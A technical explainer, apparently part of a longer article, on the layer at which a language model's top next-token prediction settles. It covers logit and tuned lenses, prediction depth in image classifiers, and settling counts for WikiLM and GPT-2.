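# The layer at which a language model's next-token prediction settles

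## How a prediction is read at each layer and when it counts as settled

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token, or piece of text. A program picks one token, appends it and runs the network again. Most current models are transformers, which pass their internal numbers through a stack of layers before producing these probabilities. Researchers can convert the numbers after each layer into a provisional prediction and see how it changes from the first layer to the last. The final choice sometimes appears early and stays, and sometimes appears only in the last layer. The depth at which the prediction stops changing matters to engineers who want to save computation by skipping layers, and to researchers who want to know what the later layers contribute. Earlier work on image classifiers used nearest-neighbour probes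 to study a similar question.

### From text to a ranking

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can take in or put out. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) examines six open models with 24 to 36 layers and vocabularies of about 128,000 to 201,000 tokens.

At each token position the model holds a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers (2,880 to 4,096 in Hu's six models). This running vector is the residual stream. A layer is one block of the transformer: an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step, which works on one position at a time. The layer computes an update and adds it to the vector already there. Writing $h_\ell$ for the vector after layer $\ell$, and leaving the other positions out of the notation,

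$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

After the last layer, $L$, the model normalizes the vector to a standard scale and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. That matrix has one row per token in the vocabulary, so the product contains one score for each token, called its logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order. Sorting the tokens by logit gives the ranking, and the first token is the top-1 prediction. Greedy decoding always emits that token, while sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities and may emit a different one.

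### The logit lens and the tuned lens

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post about GPT-2, the writer nostalgebraist applied this last step to the vectors in the middle of the network. The resulting guesses made intuitive sense and often came close to the final distribution well before the last layer. The method is now known as the logit lens:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

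*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that the logit lens sets the sum of all updates from later layers to zero. The model adds that sum to $h_\ell$ before normalizing to produce its real output.

This shortcut can misread early layers because it treats their vectors as if they were already in the format the output layer expects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls this a critical limitation of the lens. Belrose and colleagues give several reasons why an early vector may lack that format. The later updates need not average to zero, so dropping them can remove a constant shift that the output depends on. The directions in which the vectors vary also drift from layer to layer, and a few coordinates have very large variance at some layers but not at others. In GPT-Neo-2.7B,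 an open model from 2021, the lens is so biased toward some tokens that its average prediction differs from the model's own by around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often ranks the *input* token first at more than half the layers.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a learned correction for each layer:

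$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ translates the layer's vector into the form used at the final layer, and $b_\ell$ stands in for the average of the missing updates. Training starts with $A_\ell$ equal to the identity and $b_\ell$ equal to zero, which reduces the formula to the logit lens. It then adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, while the model stays frozen. Training minimizes the KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the lens's output and the model's final distribution, so it doesn't use the correct next token.

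### First arrival and settling

An invented 12-layer model is given the prompt "The capital of France is". A lens applied after each layer gives the following top two tokens.

| Layer | First place | Second place | Matches final top-1? | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | a | no | no |
| 2 | the | a | no | no |
| 3 | a | the | no | no |
| 4 | city | a | no | no |
| 5 | Paris | city | yes | no |
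| 6 | London | Paris | no | no |
| 7 | Paris | London | yes | yes |
| 8 | Paris | Lyon | yes | yes |
| 9 to 12 | Paris | London | yes | yes |

The eventual winner is "Paris". Its first arrival, the first layer at which it ranks first, is layer 5. At layer 6 "London" displaces it, and only from layer 7 does "Paris" hold first place to the end. The settling layer is therefore 7. With $t_\ell$ for the top-1 prediction at layer $\ell$, the two definitions are

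$$\text{first arrival} = \min\{\ell : t_\ell = t_L\},$$

$$\text{settling layer} = \min\{\ell : t_m = t_L \text{ for all } m \ge \ell\}.$$

Many papers call the settling layer the saturation layer. The term comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), which defines a saturation event as the update that moves the model's final prediction into first place, where it stays. In the trace, this is the update at layer 7.

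Settling depth is the settling layer divided by the number of layers, here 7/12, or 0.58. It lets readers compare models with different numbers of layers, provided the papers calculate it the same way. Hu numbers the layers from 0 and divides by $L-1$, which gives 6/11, or 0.55, for the same trace. The two conventions agree for a token that settles at the last layer and differ most for one that settles at the first.

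*Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) extended the definition to tokens of any rank. The k-th settling layer is the first layer from which the token in rank k stays the same through the final layer. In the trace, "London" is second at layer 7, "Lyon" replaces it at layer 8, and "London" is second again from layer 9 through the final layer, so the second settling layer is layer 9.

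*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) tracks only the winning token and records the first layer at which it comes within a given rank. The paper uses this earliest crossing to capture the minimum computation a token requires, and reports the last crossing in an appendix. For rank 1, the earliest crossing is first arrival and the last is the settling layer. The paper also defines the flip rate, the share of top-1 predictions at a layer that differ from the model's final prediction. In the Paris trace, layers 1 to 4 and layer 6 count as flips.

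A paper's name for a quantity can be misleading about what was measured. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a "settling depth" that is a kind of first arrival. It is computed from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another distance between distributions, between each layer's prediction and the final one. The settling depth is the first layer at which the smallest divergence so far (the running minimum) is at or below a threshold. Because a running minimum never rises, later increases in divergence don't change the result. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, as in the paper's main experiments, and the divergence is 0.4 at layer 5, 0.6 at layer 6 and 0.3 from layer 7, the formula gives layer 5, even though the prediction moves back past the threshold at layer 6. The paper presents the running minimum as enforcing a strict notion of settling, but it makes the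 criterion lenient by ignoring such reversals.

### Why agreement curves overstate settling

A common plot shows, for each layer, the share of predictions that match the final one. This agreement is simply one minus the flip rate. It is tempting to read the curve as the share of predictions that have settled, but the settled share can only be equal or lower. A prediction that has settled by layer $\ell$ matches the final one at $\ell$ and at every layer after it. Every settled prediction therefore counts towards agreement at $\ell$, while agreement also counts those that match at $\ell$ and leave again later:

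$$\text{settled by } \ell \;\le\; \text{agreement at } \ell \;=\; 1 - \text{flip rate at } \ell.$$

Suppose the prediction at layer 5 matches the final prediction for 40 of 100 prompts, but for 15 of those, like the Paris prompt, it differs from the final prediction at some later layer. Agreement at layer 5 is then 40%, and the settled share is 25%. The settled share at a layer also can't exceed the lowest agreement at any later layer, so a dip in agreement at one layer limits the settled share at every layer before it.

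A flat agreement curve does not prove that predictions are stable either, because it does not track individual predictions. For example, if half the prompts matched only at odd layers and the other half only at even layers, until all of them matched at layer 12, agreement would stay at 50% from layer 1 through layer 11, but no prediction would settle before layer 11. A real network is unlikely to alternate like this, but the curve alone cannot rule it out.

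*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of protein language models, suggests that the top prediction is often fixed well before the end of the network. It infers this from agreement with the final prediction, which was often fairly high in early layers and stayed fairly stable through much of the network. The suggestion may well be true, but confirming it would require finding the settling layer of each prediction. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) does this for tabular foundation models, which make predictions from tables of data. It finds a "stabilization depth" for each sample, defined exactly as the settling layer, and plots the cumulative share of samples that have settled by each layer.

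Agreement with the final prediction is enough for an early exit, which stops the computation at an intermediate layer and uses the top token there. Stopping the Paris trace at layer 5 would give the same token as running every layer, even though the top token would have changed for one layer before changing back.

### Choices that change the numbers

The prediction read at a given layer of the same model depends on the lens used. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the logit lens and the tuned lens on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model, counting how often the correct next token ranks first. After the first layer, the logit lens gives 3.0% and the tuned lens 9.0%. The figures rise to 10.8% and 19.0% after the seventh layer, and both lenses give 39.0% at the last. Gupta and colleagues found that even whether common or rare tokens lead the early-layer predictions depends on which of the two lenses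 is used.

Researchers disagree about which lens to use. Belrose and colleagues argue that because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, training does not reward the correction for learning more than the model has. They also report that the features the tuned lens relies on most tend to strongly influence the model's output. Lioubashevski and colleagues use the logit lens, objecting that a readout trained to approximate the final prediction could hide how lower-ranked tokens change across layers. The two lenses measure slightly different things. An early match under the tuned lens means that one affine step (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) can already recover the answer from the vector, while a match under the logit lens means that the answer is already in the form the output step uses. Neither result shows that the later layers have nothing left to do.

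Some tokens take first place only in the last layer, and whether a study counts them affects its mean settling depth. Among 10,000 examples from Wikipedia text, Geva and colleagues found that 34.15% settled only at the last layer of a 24-layer GPT-2, against 15.22% in WikiLM, a 16-layer model. Their layer-by-layer percentages for GPT-2 imply a mean settling layer of about 19.7 with the last-layer cases and 17.5 without them, or 0.82 and 0.73 as fractions of the model's depth. Hu includes such tokens. Lioubashevski and colleagues exclude them by definition and analyse only tokens whose top prediction settled within the first 85% of the layers. That is reasonable for a study of what happens after settling, which needs some later layers to examine, but the sample no longer represents all tokens. The same cut would keep only about 37% of Geva and colleagues' GPT-2 examples.

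When a prediction counts as settled depends just as much on what each layer is compared with. The measures defined so far use the model's own final prediction, right or wrong, so every example settles by the last layer. *Darkness Visible* uses the correct token instead. Under the tuned lens, the correct token doesn't rank first at any layer for 53.0% of tokens. It ranks first at some layer for the other 47%, but the model's final accuracy is only 39.0%, so for about 8% of all tokens the correct answer ranks first at some layer but not in the final prediction. The paper's "first lock-in" column records the first layer at which the correct token ranks first, even if it later loses that rank.

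For multiple-choice questions, *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) ranks the four answer options at each layer and groups them by their place in the model's final ranking. It calculates accuracy on the correct option separately. Because the ranking includes only these four options, one can lead the other three while other tokens in the vocabulary score higher than all four. The layer at which the leading option stops changing is therefore not necessarily the layer at which the prediction settles in the full vocabulary ranking.

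### Settling is visible only afterwards

None of these quantities can be measured until the full pass is complete, because the definition of settling refers to the final prediction and every layer in between. In the trace, the same token ranks first at layers 5 and 7, and the top-1 readout at those layers does not show that it will lose first place after layer 5 but keep it from layer 7 to the end. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these tools for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite the token that ranks highest at layer 10. Any early-exit rule therefore forecasts settling rather than observing it. The forecast can be good, and it may use other signals, such as the size of the lead or patterns in the vector.

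### The condition for staying settled

The additive form of the residual stream determines what has to happen for a token to keep its lead. Geva and colleagues used the same property when they noted that, with normalization left out, each update adds its own contribution to every token's logit. To test the effect of leaving it out, they compared the 30 top-scoring tokens of individual parameter vectors with and without normalization, and found an average overlap of 64.5%. That is enough to see what kinds of words a vector promotes, which was their purpose, but it is better to keep normalization when determining which token ranks first.

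In the case of RMSNorm, which all six of Hu's models use, this costs nothing. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, a positive number $r_\ell$, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight; call the list of weights $\gamma$. Let $w$ be the final winner, $v$ any rival, and $e_w$ and $e_v$ their rows in the unembedding matrix. The gap between their logits at layer $\ell$ is

$$z_w - z_v = \frac{d_v \cdot h_\ell}{r_\ell}, \qquad d_v = \gamma \odot (e_w - e_v),$$

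where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The divisor $r_\ell$ is the same for every token. It can stretch or shrink the gap but never reverse its sign, so the order of the two tokens depends only on $d_v \cdot h_\ell$, the raw lead. Raw leads add up. If $u_j$ is the update from layer $j$, the prediction has settled by layer $\ell$ exactly when

$$d_v \cdot h_\ell + \sum_{j=\ell+1}^{m} d_v \cdot u_j > 0$$

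for every rival $v$ and every layer $m$ from $\ell$ to $L$. (Ties aside, the settling layer is the smallest $\ell$ that meets this condition.) The later updates, taken together, must never close the winner's gap to any rival.

In the Paris trace, let the raw lead of "Paris" over "London" be 0.4 at layer 5. Layer 6 contributes −0.9, which changes the lead to −0.5 and puts "London" ahead. Layer 7 contributes 1.7, which puts "Paris" back ahead by 1.2. If the next five layers contribute −0.5, 0.3, −0.4, 0.9 and 0.6, the lead becomes 0.7, 1.0, 0.6, 1.5 and finally 2.1. Layers 8 and 10 favor "London", but neither contribution is large enough to erase the lead, so "Paris" stays ahead. It must also stay ahead of "Lyon", "the" and every other token in the vocabulary for the prediction to remain the same. Even a very large update can leave the top token unchanged if it moves the vector in directions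 that hardly affect these leads.

LayerNorm, the normalization in GPT-2, complicates the sum slightly. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by the standard deviation $s_\ell$, applies the weights $\gamma$ and then adds a learned bias $\beta$. Subtracting the mean does no harm to the argument: it amounts to replacing $d_v$ by $d'_v$, the same vector with its own mean removed. The bias does intrude. The requirement at each layer $m$ becomes

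$$d'_v \cdot h_m + s_m\,\beta \cdot (e_w - e_v) > 0.$$

The first term is still additive across updates, but $s_m$ is not, so a change in the vector's overall spread can in principle reverse a narrow lead by itself. The condition on accumulated updates is therefore exact for RMSNorm, and exact for LayerNorm except for this bias term. Under the tuned lens, the condition no longer has this simple form, because each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and the direction that separates "Paris" from "London" changes between layers.

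## Image classifiers: prediction depth as a measure of difficulty

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "ship" or "bird". Like a language model, it passes its input through a stack of layers. In many designs, though, the vectors change size between layers, so researchers can't directly apply the network's last step to a middle layer, as the logit lens does. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, instead compared each picture with its neighbours to measure its prediction depth, the number of layers the network needs before its answer for that picture is effectively fixed.

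### Reading a class from the nearest neighbours

Baldock and colleagues ran the training set through a trained network and stored each image's vector at every layer. To assign an image a provisional class at a given layer, they found the 30 stored vectors closest to its own at that layer and took their most common label. This is a k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) probe with k = 30. The choice of k matters little, because accuracies with k = 3, 10 and 30 differed about as much as those of networks trained from different random seeds.

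One probe reads the raw input, one reads the final softmax, and the rest sit at regular points in between. In VGG16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, there is one after each convolution, so depth can run from 0 to 14. With $c_\ell$ for the class read by probe $\ell$ and $\hat y$ for the network's own final answer,

$$\text{prediction depth} = \min\{\ell : c_m = \hat y \text{ for all } m \ge \ell\}.$$

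This is the settling-layer rule with a different readout.

Baldock and colleagues used k-NN probes instead of the more usual trained linear readout. When they tried logistic regression on VGG16, it separated the whole CIFAR10 training set after the first convolution, so almost every training picture would look settled at that point. The k-NN probes stay less accurate until the network has gathered the classes into clusters.

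### The networks and the first checks

The experiments use three architectures and four datasets. ResNet18 and VGG16 are convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, and the MLP is a plain stack of seven fully connected hidden layers. The datasets are CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), Fashion MNIST (clothing) and SVHN (digits from house numbers). For each of the twelve combinations, Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks, each on a random 90% of the training data. About 225 of the 250 therefore trained on a given picture and about 25 did not, so each picture has two average depths, one for each group. Another 25 networks per combination trained on all the data.

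The networks' accuracy was modest. ResNet18 reached 83% on CIFAR10 and 56% on CIFAR100, and the MLP reached only 29% on CIFAR100. Training used no data augmentation (altered copies of the pictures).

Average prediction depth is lowest for Fashion MNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which is the order of difficulty most people would guess. Pictures whose predictions settle at the input of ResNet18 look typical of their class, while those whose predictions settle at the softmax are mislabelled or confusing. The depths of individual pictures also agree well between random seeds and between architectures. They agree more closely between ResNet18 and VGG16 than between VGG16 and the MLP, presumably because ResNet18 and VGG16 are both convolutional.

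### Shallow predictions are steadier and more often right

Baldock and colleagues tested whether prediction depth is related to reliability. They gave each picture a consistency score, the share of networks that classify it correctly when they have not trained on it. The plot of this score against depth was symmetrical, and pictures with low depth could score very high or very low. Nearly all networks give the same answer for a low-depth picture, but that answer is sometimes wrong.

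They therefore set correctness aside. The consensus class $\bar y(x)$ is the most common answer among $r$ networks that did not train on picture $x$, and consensus-consistency is the share of them that give it:

$$C^*(x) = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_i(x) = \bar y(x)\right].$$

If 20 of 25 networks classify a picture of a cat as a dog, the picture's consistency score is at most 0.2, but its consensus-consistency is 0.8. Almost all networks agree on pictures with a small average prediction depth, and the lower bound on consensus-consistency falls roughly linearly as that depth increases. Since this is only a lower bound, most networks may still agree on a particular picture with a large prediction depth.

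The relation still holds when depth is measured on one network and agreement on 24 others, so it doesn't arise only from measuring both on the same networks. Accuracy on held-out pictures also falls as depth rises. A large depth is a useful warning sign, but a small depth doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, since the cat picture in the example could have a small depth in every network.

Shallow pictures are also learned earlier. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) had measured difficulty during training by recording when a network learns an example and how often it forgets it again. Baldock and colleagues adapted this to define the iteration learned, the first training step from which the network's predicted class equals the finished network's prediction at every later step. With $\hat y^{(t)}$ for the prediction after step $t$ and $T$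 for the last step,

$$\text{iteration learned} = \min\{t : \hat y^{(s)} = \hat y^{(T)} \text{ for all } s \ge t\}.$$

The formula is the settling rule once more, with training steps in place of layers. Iteration learned and prediction depth correlate positively across the architectures and datasets, both for training pictures and for held-out ones. (Research on the same correlation in language models comes under "Harder examples and later settling".)

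Pictures with a lower prediction depth also tend to have larger margins. The output margin is the gap between the network's two highest logits, and the input margin is the size of the smallest change to the picture that would change the predicted class. In VGG16 on CIFAR10, the correlation between a test picture's mean prediction depth and the logarithm of its margin is −0.70 for the output margin and −0.69 for the input margin.

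Baldock and colleagues then tried to change prediction depth by shrinking the output margin. They trained VGG16 to tell horses from deer using full-batch gradient descent, a very small learning rate and a loss that gives no reward for confidence. The average margin fell from 16 to 0.0002, and the training pictures formed clusters only in the latest layers. That fits the prediction, but accuracy also fell from 87.6% to 69.5%, and the probes did only slightly better than in an untrained network. Changing the loss alone cut the margin to 0.06, more than 250 times smaller than normal, without the late clustering, so a small margin is evidently not enough to make predictions late. They caution that many unknowns may have contributed to the effect.

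### Pictures with random labels

A network can learn wrong labels, and prediction depth can help show at which layers it fits them. Baldock and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR10 training pictures fixed random labels and trained VGG16 on them and the remaining pictures, using five random seeds. During training, the network first classified a mislabelled picture as what it really showed and later switched to the assigned label.

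The same sequence appeared across the layers of the finished network. In the early layers, the probes placed a mislabelled picture of a ship among other ships. In later layers, its neighbours increasingly shared its false label. The network thus seems to process the picture normally at first and override the result near the end. Baldock and colleagues connected this to an existing claim that early layers generalize while later layers memorize.

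However, the probe itself makes a late answer more likely for mislabelled images. A ship labelled "frog" starts out among ships, most of them correctly labelled, so a vote among 30 neighbours can't return "frog" until the network has moved the picture among the frogs. An earlier layer could already hold some trace that marks the picture as an exception, and the vote would miss it.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, found evidence of such a trace. They trained three image networks on data with 10% false labels, then replaced the weights of one layer at a time with weights from earlier in training. After they reset any of the final layers, the network still gave the mislabelled pictures their false labels almost as often, even when the replacement weights came from a stage when the whole network did so for fewer than 20% of them. In a stricter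 test, they completely reset one layer of a ResNet-9 and retrained it on only correctly labelled pictures, with the other layers frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled pictures their false labels.

A last layer that was never trained on the false labels can reproduce them only if the vectors it receives already contain the information. So the two results are compatible. Prediction depth records the layer where the false label wins the vote, but the weights that make it win may be spread over many earlier layers, so depth alone can't locate them.

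### The same picture in and out of the training set

Baldock and colleagues could separate different reasons for difficulty because they had two average prediction depths for each picture, one from networks that trained on it and one from networks that did not. An easy picture has a low depth in both cases. In the class "bird", small garden birds were the easiest for ResNet18. The other three combinations of low and high depth correspond to three kinds of difficult picture.

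- **Looks like a different class:** shallow when held out, deep in training. Birds in flight against a blue sky look like airplanes, and networks that have not seen the label quickly and consistently say so. Training has to overcome that resemblance. Mislabelled pictures behave in the same way.
- **Ambiguous unless the label is given:** deep when held out, shallow in training. Ostriches are an example. Given the label, the network easily connects them with other birds, but without it they may end up in another class.
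- **Ambiguous:** deep in both cases. These are unclear photographs or members of rare subgroups, and the answer can depend on the random seed.

For images that are ambiguous unless the label is given, a probe in the middle of the network can be more accurate than the network's output. Baldock and colleagues compared ResNet18's answers with those of the k-NN probe at layer 4 on the 100 most extreme such images in CIFAR10. The full network was right on 25% of them and the probe on 98%.

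The way the pictures were selected partly explains that gain. A picture is shallow in training if its neighbours share its given label from an early layer onward, so an early vote is likely to return that label. Finding such pictures also requires labels and hundreds of trained networks. The result shows that later layers can replace a correct intermediate answer with a wrong one, but it does not provide a rule for when to stop early on a new picture.

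### Suspiciously shallow answers

If a network makes many shallow predictions on a hard task, it may be using a shortcut. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) used this to test for spurious features, which correlate with the right answer in the training data but are irrelevant to the task. They trained a ResNet18 on pairs of pictures stacked vertically. Both halves predicted the class, but only the bottom half was meant to count. They then tested the network with the top half blanked.

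| Top half, spurious (mean depth) | Bottom half, intended (mean depth) | Accuracy with top half blank |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (6.8) | Fashion MNIST (3.9) | 98.95% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion MNIST (3.9) | 50.75% |
| CIFAR10 (6.8) | KMNIST (5.0) | 98.30% |
| MNIST (2.2) | KMNIST (5.0) | 50.48% |
| CIFAR10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.5% |
| KMNIST with a white patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 68.78% |

MNIST contains handwritten digits and KMNIST contains Japanese characters. With two classes, chance accuracy is 50%. The network learned the intended half when the spurious half had a greater prediction depth, but when the spurious half was clearly shallower, the network relied on it and learned almost nothing else. In the last row, the two depths are close, and the results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

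The same pattern appears in medical images. Hospitals treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so many X-rays of patients with the condition show a drain. In a 121-layer network, the mean prediction depth was 53 for X-ray data in which every patient with the condition had a drain, and 75 for data in which none did. A network trained to detect the condition had an AUC of 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.74 for those without, where 0.5 is chance. The peaks at shallow depths were visible after the first pass through the training data.

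Murali and colleagues had to change the definition of prediction depth to measure it early in training. A half-trained network has no stable answer for many pictures, so they left the depth undefined if the neighbours' vote was nearly tied at any of the last three layers. The method also requires someone to know that the task should be hard, because a peak at shallow depths is normal for an easy task.

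Murali and colleagues found the same order of difficulty for five of their datasets when they replaced prediction depth with the uncertainty of a group of simple linear models. *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (Monin, 2026) forecasts shortcut-related failures using a logistic regression on how measures such as confidence and entropy change during training. The result is a proof of principle in a controlled setting, and the method doesn't require recording the layer at which each answer settles.

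### Prediction depth beside other measures of difficulty

In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) compared a range of difficulty scores over 40 training runs of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR10. They included iteration learned but not prediction depth. A single underlying dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation among the scores, so almost any two sensible measures of difficulty will correlate. This makes the link between prediction depth and iteration learned less remarkable than it looks in isolation, a point Kwok and colleagues make directly about Baldock and colleagues' work.

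They also found that the scores were noisy. Even after averaging over five runs, a typical picture's rank differed from its rank in another five runs by 3 to 10% of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places among CIFAR10's 50,000 training pictures. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) reports a similar problem in fine-tuned classifiers. A score for how readily a network forgets each example correlated at only 0.37 to 0.59 between two runs of the same architecture, and at 0.19 and 0.30 between different architectures. Baldock and colleagues found high agreement between seeds for prediction depth itself, but these results for other scores are a reason to trust averages over many networks more than the depth of one picture in one network.

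How difficult people find a picture is a more independent check on prediction depth. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) showed people 4,771 pictures for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds and recorded how long they needed to recognize the object. A ResNet-50's predictions also settled in later layers for pictures that took people longer. But the match is loose, and even prediction depth, a learning-speed score and resistance to adversarial changes together sorted pictures into three bands of viewing time with only 47.7% accuracy.

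The mismatches can be useful. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova, 2025) presents DifficultyEyes, a visual tool that shows three measures of difficulty side by side: prediction depth, disagreement among people who labelled the picture, and the share of neighbours in raw pixel space that have a different label. Meng and colleagues tried it on a VGG16 with 89.93% accuracy, using test pictures each labelled by about 50 people. One truck, photographed without its cab, was easy by all three measures, yet the network classified it as a ship at a very small depth. The inner layers also placed some cats among other cats before the network gave a different answer, much like pictures that are ambiguous unless the label is given. Meng and colleagues suggest causes including odd viewpoints and cluttered backgrounds, but present these as guesses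 that still need testing.

### What carries over to language models

The rule transfers unchanged to language models, including its use of the model's final answer as the reference. Baldock and colleagues considered using the true class instead, but they would then have needed a separate rule for held-out images that the network misclassifies. They expected their findings to extend to larger models and other tasks, and left that for others to test.

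The readouts differ more. A k-NN probe needs labelled training examples, and its prediction depends on which of them lie nearby. A logit lens needs no labels and matches the model's output at the last layer by construction, so every token has a settling layer. If the last k-NN probe disagrees with the network, the picture gets no depth. This happened to fewer than 1 in 10,000 pictures, so it hardly affects the vision results. It could matter more with a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens, many of them too rare to supply 30 neighbours.

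The comparison between training and held-out depth is also hard to repeat, because it requires knowing exactly what each model trained on and training many more models without particular examples. Training these extra models takes little compute for a ResNet18 but a very large amount for a large language model.

Researchers can run the label-noise experiment on smaller language models if the task is classification. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, fine-tuned four 12-layer models on 12 text classification tasks after changing 15% of the training labels. Altering any single layer usually undid less than 15% of the memorized false labels. In the two tasks they examined most closely, they had to alter 7 to 10 layers to undo them all. Which layers mattered depended on the task, and deeper layers mattered more where the model generalized better. These results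 agree with Maini and colleagues' finding that no single late layer holds the exceptions. A false label differs from a passage that a model can recite, and "Memorized sequences" discusses the apparent conflict between the findings on each.

The biggest difference is that a picture in CIFAR10 has one official class, even if people sometimes disagree about it, while a sentence can have several good continuations. After "She put her keys on the", the words "table", "counter" and "desk" all fit. If "table" overtakes "counter" only in the last layer, the prediction may have been difficult, or the model may have identified both words as equally good early on and ranked "table" slightly higher only at the end. A late settling layer can therefore reflect several good continuations as well as difficulty. Two models can also choose different words without differing in any important way, so low consensus-consistency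 would not mean what it means for pictures.

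## Where in the network the top prediction settles

In most language models that researchers have measured, more than half of the predictions settle in the last third of the layers. The share that settles earlier varies widely between models. The most detailed layer-by-layer counts still come from two models of GPT-2's generation, while counts for newer models use less text or measure something slightly different.

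### Counts on Wikipedia text

The earliest of these counts measured whether each layer's top token agreed with the final prediction, not whether it had settled. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) ran a 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, on 4,000 passages held out from training. Just before each layer's feed-forward step, they multiplied the residual stream by the output matrix and checked whether the top token matched the model's final choice. It matched in the bottom few layers for roughly a third of the passages, and the share grew rapidly from layer 10 onward.

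In their 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues directly counted how often the top prediction settled at each layer, both in this model, which they call WikiLM, and in a 24-layer GPT-2. They used 10,000 examples from the same held-out text. The percentages below are their layer-by-layer results added up for each quarter of the network.

| Where the prediction settles | WikiLM (16 layers) | GPT-2 (24 layers) |
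|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the layers | 28.8% | 6.5% |
| Second quarter | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Third quarter | 18.9% | 14.7% |
| Last quarter | 45.7% | 73.0% |
| Last layer alone (included in the last quarter) | 15.2% | 34.2% |

Most of WikiLM's top predictions settle either early or late in the network. Layer 3 is where 13.7% of them settle, more than at any other layer except the last, while only about 1% settle at each of layers 5 and 6. Very few of GPT-2's predictions settle early. Halfway through the network, 35.4% of WikiLM's predictions have settled, compared with 12.4% of GPT-2's. The share of settled predictions passes 50% at layer 12 of 16 in WikiLM and at layer 22 of 24 in GPT-2.

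The 2020 result measured only agreement, so it could not show whether the third of predictions that matched early stayed the same. 28.8% of WikiLM's predictions had settled by layer 4 and 32.8% by layer 7, so most of the early matches evidently lasted. The samples differ, but the model and the source of the text are the same.

Geva and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 settles later because it has more layers over which to build a prediction. That may be part of the reason, but the models also differ in other ways. WikiLM was trained on the same kind of article it was tested on and has a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words. GPT-2 was trained on web pages and uses 50,257 tokens, many of them pieces of words. The readout may also suit WikiLM better, since the paper's formulas leave out GPT-2's final normalization. Two models are not enough to separate these explanations.

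The 2022 paper also gives a count of saturation events that doesn't quite fit the table. Among 2,000 examples, it reports 1,184 events in WikiLM (59%) and 1,579 in GPT-2 (79%), counting only those that a feed-forward step caused before the last layer. The WikiLM number is plausible, because about 85% of its predictions settle before the last layer and attention steps could cause the remaining events. But only about 66% of GPT-2's predictions settle before the last layer, and each can settle only once, so 79% is too high. Random variation between samples is much too small to explain the gap. The two totals would fit if they had been swapped, though nothing in the paper confirms this. The layer-by-layer figures are safer to use because they agree with the paper's discussion, which describes WikiLM as the model with more saturation events.

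### How a token reaches first place

Geva and colleagues collected these events to find out how a feed-forward step puts a token in first place. The output of the step is a sum of fixed vectors $v_i$, each multiplied by a coefficient $m_i$ that depends on the input:

$$\text{FFN}(h) = \sum_i m_i v_i.$$

In both models, each layer has 4,096 of these vectors. Each term of the sum, $m_i v_i$, is called a sub-update. Ignoring normalization, it adds $e_w \cdot m_i v_i$ to the logit of token $w$, where $e_w$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. A token can therefore reach the top because sub-updates raise its logit or lower the logits of the tokens above it.

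To find out which happens, Geva and colleagues took the ten largest sub-updates in each event, measured by $|m_i|\,\lVert v_i\rVert$, and recorded how much each one added to one token's score. In saturation events, this was the token that permanently took first place. For comparison, they also measured tokens that lost first place, using the update at which the leading token fell furthest in the ranking. This gave 1,909 comparison events in WikiLM and 1,996 in GPT-2. The scores below are averages over all events.

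| Model | Token | Highest of the ten scores | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLM | Promoted | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM | Displaced | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |
| GPT-2 | Promoted | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 | Displaced | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

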